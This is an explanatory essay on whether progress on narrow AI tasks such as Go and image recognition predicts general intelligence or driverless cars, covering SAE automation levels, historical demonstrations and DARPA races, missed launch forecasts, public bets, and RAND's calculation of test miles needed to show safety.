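# Does progress on narrow AI tasks predict general intelligence and self-driving cars?

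## The question and the terms it needs

Computer programs now beat the best human players of Go, a board game in which two people take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The rules stay the same throughout the game, both players can see everything that matters, and a count at the end decides the winner. AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, is the best known of these programs. Its victories led many people to expect much more from artificial intelligence (AI) than skill at Go.

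Driving in a city is a different sort of problem, because no rule book covers situations such as a wire hanging over the street, and there is no final score to show whether the car did well. In March 2023, after a storm in San Francisco, two driverless Cruise taxis drove through yellow caution tape and onto fallen power lines, as ABC7 News reported. One of them caught a wire of the city's bus network and dragged it up the rest of the block, according to Slashdot's *Driverless Taxis are Causing More 'Disruptions', San Francisco Officials Complain*, which relays the San Francisco Chronicle. The transit agency had already cut the power, but Cruise staff had to manually back the car up half a block to take the tension off the wire. Cruise said that some of its cars had entered areas with fallen trees or lines that night and had driven on without help.

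Does success on narrow AI tasks show how close anyone is to building self-driving cars or general intelligence? Two critics come up often in this dispute. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) argues that an advance on one task is a poor measure of how far away general intelligence is. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, distinguishes a machine's performance on one occasion from its competence. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he grades his own dated forecasts about driverless cars for the eighth year in a row.

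A narrow task is a bounded problem with a fixed form of input and a fixed measure of success, such as playing Go or labelling photographs by what they show. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, for example, tests how well programs answer questions about written text. Mitchell reports that by 2021 the best programs had outscored the humans tested on it, who were typically paid online workers.

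General intelligence is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Many forecasters judge it by how much human work a machine can do, and say a machine has it once it can do nearly all of that work. Mitchell sees human intelligence as a tightly connected whole that includes common sense, emotion and a body, and thinks it is far from clear that a machine could have one part without the rest.

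### Three inferences

People who argue about AI progress and driverless cars often slide between three claims that need quite different evidence.

An observer who sees a program win at Go might conclude that general intelligence, meaning machines that can do most things, is now nearer. The main support for this conclusion would be evidence that whatever produced the win also helps with tasks the system wasn't trained for. If researchers compared many systems and found that the better Go players were also better at planning journeys and understanding contracts, that would be much stronger evidence than a second program winning at a different game, the only one it was built to play.

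Inferring progress in driving from narrow success has a more modest target than inferring progress toward general intelligence. For example, an observer sees software name the objects in a photograph more accurately than people do and concludes that driverless cars are close. The natural check is to rank several driving systems by their scores on the narrow test and see whether the order is the same on the road, as measured by crashes or calls for human help. Showing that a method from the narrow task made a particular car drive better would also be evidence, but only about that method.

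Another inference is from general AI progress to driving. It starts with a model that already handles many kinds of work, such as a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and often from images too. People who make this inference expect that a system that can explain what caution tape means should be able to stop for it. Engineers would have to test this on the road rather than with exams, by putting a more general model into the same car, on the same streets, and finding that it fails less often. The model would also have to respond in time, since a chatbot can take half a minute to reply and a car at 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second.

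A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone may think that success at Go is no evidence about general intelligence and still expect general models to solve driving. Someone else may expect patient, specialised engineering to produce driverless taxis without general intelligence.

Much of the disagreement is about whether driving needs general intelligence. Most miles are routine. The difficulty is the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, such as the wire, the tape, or a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a street. If a car can only handle these by understanding the world roughly as people do, then anyone who infers progress in driving from a narrow success must also defend the inference to general intelligence. If engineers can cover enough of the tail with data, maps, cautious rules and a person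 on call, the inference to driving doesn't depend on the inference to general intelligence.

### What "predicts" can mean

The word "predicts" causes trouble of its own, because it can mean at least three things here.

"Predict" can mean that builders of the later system need what the narrow system achieved, or something like it. It can mean that systems, or years, with better narrow results also tend to have better driving or broader ability. Or it can mean that the narrow result lets someone set a date for the later system, as when a company shows a car driving itself around a test track and promises a product in three years.

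A skill can be necessary for driving without predicting how well a system drives. Every serious driving system can pick out a pedestrian in plain daylight, and a car that could not would be useless. But a test of that skill would barely separate the good systems from the mediocre ones, because they would all pass. A weak correlation among today's systems therefore does not show that the skill is unimportant. Two tasks can also improve together when progress on one does not help the other. Go programs and driving software might improve over the same years because both use faster chips and receive more money, even if nothing learned from Go ever reached a car.

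Setting a date is the most demanding kind of prediction. A forecaster needs to know whether the work is heading towards the goal, how much remains and how fast it is getting done, and a demonstration usually shows only the first of these, if that. Missed launch dates are therefore good evidence against using demonstrations to predict when self-driving cars will arrive. They are much weaker evidence that the approach behind those demonstrations won't work, since a project can be late and still succeed. Similarly, an argument that skill at Go is no step towards common sense leaves open whether progress in games correlates with progress elsewhere.

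### Levels and operating domains

"Self-driving" covers everything from a car that holds its lane to a taxi with an empty front seat, and for that reason most of the industry uses a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has six levels. In short form, with an example of each:

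| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the car may warn or brake for a moment | A car with automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The system handles steering or speed; the human supervises throughout | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead |
| 2 | The system handles steering and speed; the human supervises throughout | Tesla's hands-free driving functions in the US |
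| 3 | The system drives under defined conditions; the human takes over after an alert or an evident fault | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The system drives under defined conditions; nobody has to take over to keep the risk down | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | The system drives in all conditions in which a human could | None; Brooks knew of no company claiming it in January 2026 |

The big change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the human is still the driver, even with hands off the wheel. From Level 3 up, the system drives while it is on, and the manufacturer takes on the liability, as S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) explains. If something goes wrong, a Level 3 car can hand control to the person in the seat, but a Level 4 car has to reach safety without that person's help.

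The scale describes the role that the designers gave a system rather than grading how well the system performs it. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is neglecting the job of driver but still has it. A level applies to whichever feature is switched on at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in a car park. The document that defines the levels is not a safety standard.

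A car operating at Level 4 can still hit a cable hanging in the road. In December 2025, a Waymo car travelling at 25 miles an hour in San Francisco hit a utility line hanging in its lane. Waymo's report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists the car as operating at Level 4 at the time. An earlier report to NHTSA, from February 2025, describes another Waymo car at Level 4 hitting a line that hung across both lanes, at 14 miles an hour. Level 4 means that no human on board was supposed to prevent these collisions.

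The "defined conditions" in the table are the system's operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds in which its designers intend it to drive. Engineers call this the operational design domain, and ACT Research quotes SAE's definition of it as the "specific conditions" for which designers intend a system or feature. For example, S&P Global notes that until regulators and carmakers raised the speeds, German Level 3 systems worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Brooks recalls that Cruise, in its early days, shut its service down at any hint of fog, which is common in the city where it operated.

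A level is therefore not very informative without its domain. A shuttle that drives slowly around a fenced campus on dry afternoons and a taxi that crosses a large city at night can both be at Level 4, though the taxi is the greater achievement. Designers can reach Level 4 sooner by restricting the domain, and then expand it street by street. However, they cannot eliminate the long tail of rare events this way. Even if they exclude snow, for example, a wire may fall on any street in the domain.

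### When people step in

Companies usually test self-driving cars with a human safety driver before running them without one. A disengagement is a moment during a test when the safety driver takes over or the system hands over control. For example, the driver might grab the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, or the system might lose track of the lane at roadworks and alert the driver to take over. The number of disengagements depends on the driver and the route as well as the software, since a nervous driver takes over sooner than a relaxed one, and a route full of roadworks leads to more takeovers with either driver.

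Remote assistance is advice that a distant human gives a driverless car without steering it in real time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm. In an explanation that Brooks quotes, Waymo said these requests spiked and piled up. Cars sat waiting, some of them in the middle of junctions, and the company suspended the service, as Fortune (2025) reported.

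Brooks and the industry disagree about whether a car that gets this kind of help is at Level 4. Brooks says that it falls somewhat short, because companies originally promised a car that went where you told it with no further human control. SAE International (2021), however, added terms for remote support to the standard, and AVSC (2026), a consortium with ties to SAE, published training guidance for remote assistants that described their work as support for vehicles at Levels 4 and 5. The wording of the 2026 edition seems to favour the industry, because it requires that human *driving* not be needed to reduce risk, and a person who responds to a request from a stationary car is not driving it.

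Brooks has the stronger argument on cost, though. If each car needs frequent advice, the company has only replaced a driver with part of an office worker's time, and he expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business makes money. Brooks writes that people believe the rate to be once every few miles, but this is hearsay, since he also says the companies do not advertise the figure.

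### Capability and reliability

A system has a capability if it can do a task at all, so one success is enough to show it. Reliability depends on how often the system fails, which for cars means failures per mile, and a single demonstration gives almost no evidence of that rate.

Suppose that a car meets one awkward situation every ten miles and handles 99.9 per cent of them, so it fails about once in 10,000 miles. A second car handles only 99 per cent and fails about once in 1,000 miles. A journalist who takes one ten-mile ride in each will probably see no failures, and may well write the same article about both. But if 1,000 of each car drive 100 miles a day, the better fleet will fail about ten times a day and the worse one about a hundred.

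Occasional failures matter much less in Go. A program that loses one game in a hundred against the world's best players is an excellent Go program, and a loss has no consequences beyond the game. A fleet of self-driving cars that failed at the same rate at awkward moments in traffic would be the worse of the two fleets.

A count of failures also depends on which events it includes. A crash is a failure by any definition. A car that stops safely but blocks a bus for ten minutes has failed the bus passengers, while a car that asks for advice and then drives on costs its owner some money but may not affect anyone else. Waymo said that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, which is strong evidence that they can handle such signals, at least with a person available to confirm. The jams that evening came from requests that nobody answered quickly enough,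 and a company that counted only collisions would have missed those jams.

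## 1995 to 2019: how demonstrations and game victories became launch dates

Forecasts that cars will soon drive themselves are much older than any software that could do it. *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), drawing on a history by Peter Norton, reports that General Motors promised at the 1939 World's Fair that autonomous vehicles would arrive by 1960, and promised them again at the 1964 fair. Forecasters in 1939 had no AI to extrapolate from, but by 1995 they could point to real cars that did part of the driving.

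### Two long drives in 1995

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, took a Pontiac minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. The van steered itself for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles, or about 98 per cent, according to the university's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). They promoted the trip as "No Hands Across America", but they worked the throttle and brake themselves the whole way, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*.

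The steering program, RALPH, searched video of the road ahead for anything that could show where the lane ran, such as painted markings, road edges, ruts, discoloured strips or the position of the car in front. From these it estimated the centre of the lane and steered towards it. It had no detailed map, and the researchers used GPS only to calculate their speed. The program sometimes failed on fresh asphalt without markings, in low sun or in shadows, and then one of the researchers took the wheel.

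The 98 per cent measures lane-keeping, because a person decided throughout how fast to go and when to stop. Pomerleau's forecast was cautious by later standards. He recalled that the team put fully autonomous driving 10 to 20 years away. In 2015, when the 20 years were up, he said that autonomous vehicles were still five or ten years from reaching the market, and that the old prediction "wasn't that far off".

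Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich ran a harder test that November. Their car, VaMP, drove from Munich to Odense in Denmark, and the computer controlled both speed and steering for more than 1,600 kilometres (about 1,000 miles), according to Dyna-Vision's *A.3.8 Long distance drive VaMP 1995*. The car usually travelled at 80 to 130 kilometres an hour and reached 180 on an empty stretch of autobahn. It changed lanes more than 400 times, but the safety driver had to trigger each change because the car's vision system did not cover the road behind. At top speed he also had to watch for obstacles far ahead. The group had already taken a guest along a busy three-lane motorway near Paris in October 1994, at up to 130 kilometres an hour, according to Dyna-Vision's *T.2 Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites*.

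VaMP's longest stretch without an interruption was about 160 kilometres, which was remarkable for 1995 but far too short for a car without a driver. The engineers listed what the next car needed, including colour vision, because German roadworks have yellow lines beside the usual white ones. A human had done much of the error checking on the drive to Odense, and the engineers' main conclusion was that the system had to be able to detect its own errors at every stage, from finding edges in the picture to choosing a manoeuvre.

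Twenty years later the parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi from San Francisco to New York. The car drove itself for 99 per cent of the 3,400 miles, according to Fox Business' *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*. It had radar, cameras and lasers, and handled traffic circles as well as open highway. A driver stepped in at a construction zone, and again when the car did not move into a busy left lane.

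The headline figure, the share of miles driven under computer control, rose from 98 to 99 per cent in two decades, during which the cars improved enormously. Someone judging by that percentage would have thought the work almost finished in 1995 and seen almost no progress by 2015. It is a poor basis for predicting a launch date because it depends heavily on how much of the driving the computer has been given and how many of the miles are easy.

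### The DARPA races

The next demonstrations began with a goal set by the US Congress that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, thought a prize would be the quickest way to make progress. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, with nobody aboard and in under ten hours, according to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004).

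Fifteen vehicles qualified for the race on 13 March 2004. The best one travelled 7.4 miles, about 5 per cent of the course, before it veered off a mountain switchback and got caught on a bank of earth. A football-sized rock stopped another. One halted on a steep hill because its software did not give it enough throttle, and one flipped over at its first right-angle turn. TerraMax, a huge truck, repeatedly backed away from bushes it detected near the road and got no further than 1.2 miles.

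In the days before the race, eight teams completed a 1.4-mile qualifying course with obstacles that DARPA had designed to resemble the real ones. Only four vehicles got past the second mile in the desert, so the short test was a weak predictor of performance on a longer test of the same skill.

The popular press described the race as a failure, but DARPA counted it a success, mostly because it had drawn new people into the field. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) gives a technical reason as well: the leading vehicles had sustained speeds that nobody had demonstrated before.

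The rerun on 8 October 2005 favours the optimists. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's car, Stanley, won the $2 million prize in 6 hours 53 minutes, according to DARPA. Less than nineteen months earlier, the best vehicle had covered only a twentieth of that year's course. A sceptic who had concluded from the 2004 failures that the task was decades away would have been badly wrong.

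But the desert races left out most of what makes driving hard. DARPA prescribed the route, and nothing else on the course moved. The vehicles had to find the track, stay on it and avoid fixed obstacles at speed, but they didn't have to predict what other drivers would do.

DARPA added other traffic in the Urban Challenge of November 2007. Eleven of the 89 registered teams reached the final. Their cars had to merge, park, overtake and wait their turn at junctions, at up to 30 miles an hour. The course was 60 miles long according to Urmson and colleagues, and 55 according to MIT News. Six cars finished. Carnegie Mellon's entry, Boss, came first in just over four hours, according to DARPA. The judges also considered driving style, and a car that repeatedly rolled through stop signs would probably not have won however fast it was, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion Robot Car Declared*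 (2007).

Boss carried 17 sensors, mainly lasers and radar, plus satellite positioning. Its software combined their readings into a model of the road, fixed obstacles and other vehicles, and predicted where each vehicle would be over the next few seconds. It then generated possible paths along the lane and chose the best one that avoided a collision. Much of the information came from a digital map that already contained the lanes, speed limits and stop lines.

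The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights. Apart from the other robots, the traffic was staged, and its drivers knew they were part of a test. Even so, two of the robots collided. Cornell's car, Skynet, stopped in the middle of the road. MIT's car, Talos, pulled up behind it, and its software classified Skynet as a stationary object and began to pass. As Talos moved back into the lane, Skynet started up again and hit it. Neither car was damaged.

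During eight days of qualifying runs, the robots struck only one of the cars with human drivers. DARPA calls this amazing on its archived contest page and credits both the teams' progress and its own attention to safety. That seems fair as a judgment of capability by the standards of 2007, but one collision in eight days from a few dozen cars on a closed course would be terrible reliability for a taxi service.

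Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge* quotes William Whittaker, who led the winning team, as saying, "Once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back." The races did change minds. Google started its self-driving project, the future Waymo, in January 2009, and Chris Urmson, the technical director behind Boss, later led it. The races were a real step towards today's driverless taxis, but they were almost no help in estimating how much work remained.

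### Photographs, Go and the one-second rule

The results that excited people after 2010 came from tasks further removed from driving. In 2012 a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples through many layers of simple units, won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, the winner missed the right category about 15 per cent of the time, and its nearest rival missed it about 26 per cent of the time. Brooks, who is no enthusiast, writes that these networks "unexpectedly crushed" many other approaches to computer vision.

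In 2012 it was reasonable to infer from this that cars would soon recognize objects better. Boss's map of fixed obstacles recorded that something was there but made no attempt to classify it, which Urmson and colleagues list as a disadvantage. A car that cannot tell a bush from a boulder has to treat both as boulders, which had already caused trouble for TerraMax. Software that can identify what is in a camera image fills this gap.

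A finished self-driving car needs more than better image recognition. A photograph contest doesn't test judgments of speed or distance, and the task ends once the software answers. The software gets credit for "bicycle" whether the bicycle is leaning on a wall or swerving into the road. The contest also allows five guesses per photograph, which a car does not get.

AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016 is even weaker evidence. The argument from Go to driving depends on the method they share. Mitchell credits deep networks with all the major AI advances of the decade before 2021, including speech recognition, translation, image recognition and game playing. If one technique works in so many fields, it is natural to expect it to work for driving next. DeepMind's researchers encouraged people to read more into the win by describing Go as one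 of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging, and cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades is easy for people but was much harder than Go for the AI systems of the time.

Self-driving cars gain less than it seems from sharing a technique with AlphaGo, which could practise in a way that no car can. Because the rules of Go are complete, a program can play itself millions of times and know for certain who won each game. To practise driving this way, a program would need an equally exact simulation of cyclists, delivery drivers and children.

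The dates also make it hard to blame AlphaGo for the promises about self-driving cars. Nissan, Elon Musk and Google's Sergey Brin had all made well-known forecasts before the match with Lee, and Brin made his shortly before the ImageNet result came out. AlphaGo probably made such promises easier to believe, but that is different from giving anyone a reason for them.

Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, made the most explicit link between narrow results and everyday tasks. In a 2016 article that Mitchell quotes, he offered the rule of thumb that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes most people under a second. Driving seems to fit this rule well, since a driver usually needs less than a second to see brake lights and slow down, notice that the car has drifted and correct it, or see that a gap is too small.

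However, Ng's rule doesn't account for how rare mistakes must be. An app that sorts holiday photos is still useful if it gets one in a hundred wrong, but a self-driving car that misread one red light in a hundred would run a red light every few days on an ordinary commute. Under Ng's rule, both tasks are equally ready for automation, even though the car needs an error rate many orders of magnitude lower, and proving that it has reached that rate takes an enormous number of miles.

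Mitchell objects instead to the assumption that quick thoughts are simple. She says Ng vastly underestimated how much unconscious perception goes into a one-second judgment. The collision between Talos and Skynet illustrates this. A person behind a stopped car can often tell at a glance whether it has broken down or is about to pull away by looking at the driver's head, the lights or what is happening further up the road. Boss's software handled the problem by checking whether a vehicle's measured speed had stayed above or below a threshold for long enough. That works well in many cases, but it is much cruder than the human judgment, even though the human judgment is faster.

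Ng qualified his rule with "probably", and it is a decent way to pick tasks worth trying. It fits many components of driving, such as spotting lane markings or other cars. But being able to automate each of these judgments does not mean the car can make all of them without supervision.

### The promised dates

Most of the famous forecasts came from people building or selling cars, or from journalists writing about them. Brin spoke at the signing of California's law on self-driving cars, and Ford and Nissan made formal announcements. Mitchell collected the two press forecasts in the table, and the Audi entry comes from Brooks.

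| Who | When made | What they promised, and by when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | 1939 | Autonomous vehicles by 1960 | Not met |
| Dean Pomerleau | 1995 | Fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, so by 2015 | Not met; in 2015 he added five to ten years |
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people could experience self-driving cars within five years, so by 2017 | Late; by Brooks's account, Waymo began a taxi service with no driver in the car in 2019, in one Arizona suburb |
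| Nissan | 2013 | Commercially viable self-driving cars by 2020 | Not met |
| The Guardian | 2015 | Readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020 | Not met |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Not met |
| Business Insider | 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020 | Not met |
| Ford | 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing, by 2021 | Not met |
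| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Not met |
| Audi | By 2017 | A fully autonomous car by 2017 | Not met |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | A million self-driving Teslas by the end of 2020 | Not met; Brooks counts zero driverless Tesla taxis at that date |

These forecasts were based on different evidence. Pomerleau had just crossed a continent in the van, and Google's engineers had been testing cars on public roads for more than three years when Brin spoke. Both men were extrapolating from driving done with a person ready to take over. They underestimated how much harder it is to build a car that never needs that person than one that usually drives well.

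The dates from Ford and Nissan look more like business plans. A carmaker decides years in advance what it wants to sell, announces a year, and then pays engineers to meet that date. The date shows what the company intends and what it wants investors to believe, not how fast the technology is improving.

Musk could extrapolate from a driver-assistance system that Tesla already had on the road, but he was also talking about a product that Tesla was selling. He made the 2019 forecast at an event for investors. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks quotes the journalist Victor Luckerson, who reported Musk as saying that a million cars would have self-driving hardware reliable enough that nobody would need to pay attention. Mitchell quotes Musk as including the software too. Brooks remembers the promise as a million robotic taxis, and he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every one that existed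 on the last day of 2020. The differences between these versions matter because a company can put the right cameras and computers in a million cars without any of them being able to drive itself.

None of these promises obviously depended on ImageNet or Go. If narrow AI results contributed, they probably did so by making the business plans sound plausible to investors and the press.

The broadest tally of such promises is a list of forecasts by industry leaders that Brooks took from a website in 2017. In January 2022, he counted 23 predictions, of which 17 had come due, and judged that none had happened or was close to happening. In January 2026, he counted 20, of which 18 had come due, and judged that none of those 18 had come true, on time or late. He also marked several that the companies had withdrawn or rescheduled.

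Bad luck could not plausibly explain eighteen misses out of eighteen. But the total changed between the two editions, and a website that collects executives' forecasts is not a fair sample of what informed people believed. The claim that none has come true even late also depends on Brooks's strict standard for taxis with remote assistance. Someone who accepts such taxis as self-driving might count a few of the predictions as late rather than failed, though all eighteen would still have missed their dates.

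### Forecasters with no cars to sell

Not everyone was this optimistic, according to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Almost everybody he spoke to disagreed with him, so he went on to make similar bets about a dozen times. Christiano (2023) conceded in *Self-driving car bets* that he had lost, as only Phoenix clearly met the standard by then.

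He had put the probability at 60 per cent in April 2016, 50 to 60 per cent in mid-2017, and under 50 per cent by 2018. He thought that seven years was a long time, and that people were too confident when they extrapolated from what cars could not yet do. His reasoning didn't involve Go or photographs, and he had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. Looking back, he thought 30 to 40 per cent would have been a better estimate on the same evidence, and that 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

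He also describes the other side of the bets. Three of the people he talked to worked on self-driving cars, and they thought even 50 per cent was crazy. He traces the impression of wild optimism to vague headlines, to Musk, and to the companies' high valuations, which a modest chance of a huge market could justify. His account covers only his own acquaintances, so it cannot settle what the whole field believed. It is still a useful correction to the table above, because newspapers cover executives who promise a car for 2020 but usually not engineers who expect it to take much longer.

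Christiano also wrote that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess from scores on academic tests. One reader explained in a reply to the post that engineers solve the problem everybody regards as the main obstacle, then discover a long series of smaller ones they also have to solve before anyone can use the product. Forecasters who see only the main obstacle will therefore predict launch dates that are too early.

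Christiano nevertheless made another forecast in the same discussion. His median estimate was that the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities within two and a half years, around the start of 2026. Almost three years later, a reader asked how this had gone. Christiano replied under *Self-driving car bets* that Waymo's website listed 11 cities, all among the 50 largest, though he thought a few still had waiting lists. He expected the forecast to come true at most about half a year late. That would mean the ten cities he had bet on in 2016 took a little over ten years instead of seven. He added that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016.

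Another public bet is still open. In March 2022 John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game *Doom*, bet that completely autonomous cars would be commercially available to passengers in major US cities by 1 January 2030. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' website Stack Overflow, bet against him, and the loser will give $10,000 to a charity of the winner's choice. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Atwood (2022) says he took the bet because he thinks everyone underestimates how hard fully autonomous driving is.

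The terms favour Atwood more than they first appear to. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States, which is an easy condition for Carmack to meet. But the cars must meet Level 5, with exceptions only for natural disasters and emergencies. A Level 4 taxi service could carry millions of people across all ten cities by 2030, and Carmack would still lose if its cars stayed within a mapped area or stopped for snow.

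## 2016: how many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Carmack and Atwood can settle their bet by checking what passengers can buy in 2030. Checking whether the cars are safe is harder, because human drivers crash so rarely. Americans have about 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles they drive, or one every 526,000 miles. A car that drove 99.99 per cent of its miles without a crash would score very well by the standards of most AI benchmarks, but it would crash about 50 times as often as people do.

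Deaths are much rarer than crashes, at 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If only deaths count as failures, human drivers succeed on 99.9999989 per cent of their miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far a self-driving car would have to go to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles, more than any other developer's.

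### The calculation

Suppose that a car has a chance F of killing someone in any given mile. It gets through one mile without a death with probability 1 − F. If the miles are independent of each other, it gets through n miles with probability (1 − F)^n. When F is high, a long run without a death would be a fluke, and the confidence C that a tester can claim after such a run is one minus the chance of that fluke:

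C = 1 − (1 − F)^n

Solving for n gives the number of miles:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 per cent confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), which is about −3. At the death rate for human drivers, the bottom is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the two gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

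The 95 per cent means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of driving that far without killing anyone. It does not mean that the car has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

To estimate roughly how far a driverless car must go without a failure to show that it is as safe as human drivers, multiply the average distance between human failures by three. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, applied this shortcut to New York's taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with a death or serious injury in 2015. That is one such crash every 134 million miles, so a driverless car would need to drive about 400 million miles without one.

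Injury rates take far fewer miles to test than death rates because injuries are more common. There are 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 71 times the number of deaths. Putting F = 0.00000077 into the same formula gives 3.9 million miles, which the same 100 cars could drive in two months. For reported crashes of any kind, the formula gives 1.6 million miles, or one month of driving.

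All of these figures assume a test with no failures. Google's cars had already been in 11 crashes by the end of 2015, two of them with injuries. A tester can allow for failures but must then drive farther. Permitting one death raises the distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The tester also has to set this allowance in advance. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out that extending a test after a failure raises the chance of passing an unsafe car.

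### Showing that a car is better than human drivers

Most people want driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, and want to know by how much. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles for those questions too, all at 95 per cent confidence:

| What the tester wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than human drivers, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
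| The car's failure rate to within 20 per cent, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car is better than human drivers, if its true rate is 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The numbers in the second row are so large because a tester must see many failures to estimate their rate precisely. An estimate within 20 per cent takes about 96 failures, and at the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The third row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. Accepting a one-in-two chance reduces the deaths figure in that row to 5 billion miles. If the chance stays at one in five but the car is only 5 per cent better than human drivers, the test needs 215 billion miles.

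Researchers have disputed some details of RAND's analysis. Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is right, but it changes the human rate by only about 9 per cent. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and two companies for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters less for RAND's billion-mile tests, which would each involve dozens of deaths, enough for the approximation to work.

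A car that is much better than human drivers needs far fewer miles to show that it is safe. In April 2016, Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability (Fortune, 2016). She was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Kusano and colleagues found an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with a reported injury after only 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles.

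### Assumptions behind the numbers

The formula uses a single F for every mile, so the car must be as likely to fail on the last mile of the test as on the first. This means nobody can change the software during the test. The test roads must also resemble the roads where the car will drive.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in a mailing-list discussion of the RAND report that every software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate the earlier miles as evidence of safety (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) finds that Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 cover three software versions in four cities. By the paper's rough mileage estimates, Waymo reported more than twice as many crashes per mile in San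 Francisco as in Phoenix, so the mix of cities alone can change a fleet's crash rate.

A strict tester would restart the mileage count with every new version of the software, and so would never finish a test of the death rate. Most engineers would reasonably count some of the previous version's record toward a slightly revised one, but the formula doesn't include a way to calculate how much.

The human baseline also changes. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many minor crashes are missing from the statistics. Koopman says companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing easy driving with an average that includes hard driving. The number of miles required also depends on the safety target. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the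 same formula with a lower death rate and a safety factor of two, and gets 844 million miles.

Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* agrees that the assumptions are normally wrong but still defends the calculation, because if a company would have too little evidence even in the best case, where nothing changes, its claim is overoptimistic. The RAND calculation seems much more useful for exposing claims based on too few miles than for certifying a car.

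### The long tail

Companies also use test miles to find faults. When something goes wrong, engineers fix it and the car drives again. Koopman thinks this process could stall well before the car is safe, because there may be too many kinds of rare event.

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines a car that meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. Suppose first that there are 100 kinds of surprise, each turning up once every 100 million miles. The testers will see each kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all.

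Now suppose that there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles. The car still meets a surprise every million miles, but a billion miles of testing reveal only 1 per cent of the kinds. After the engineers have fixed all of these, about a thousand faults, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises, an improvement of 1 per cent.

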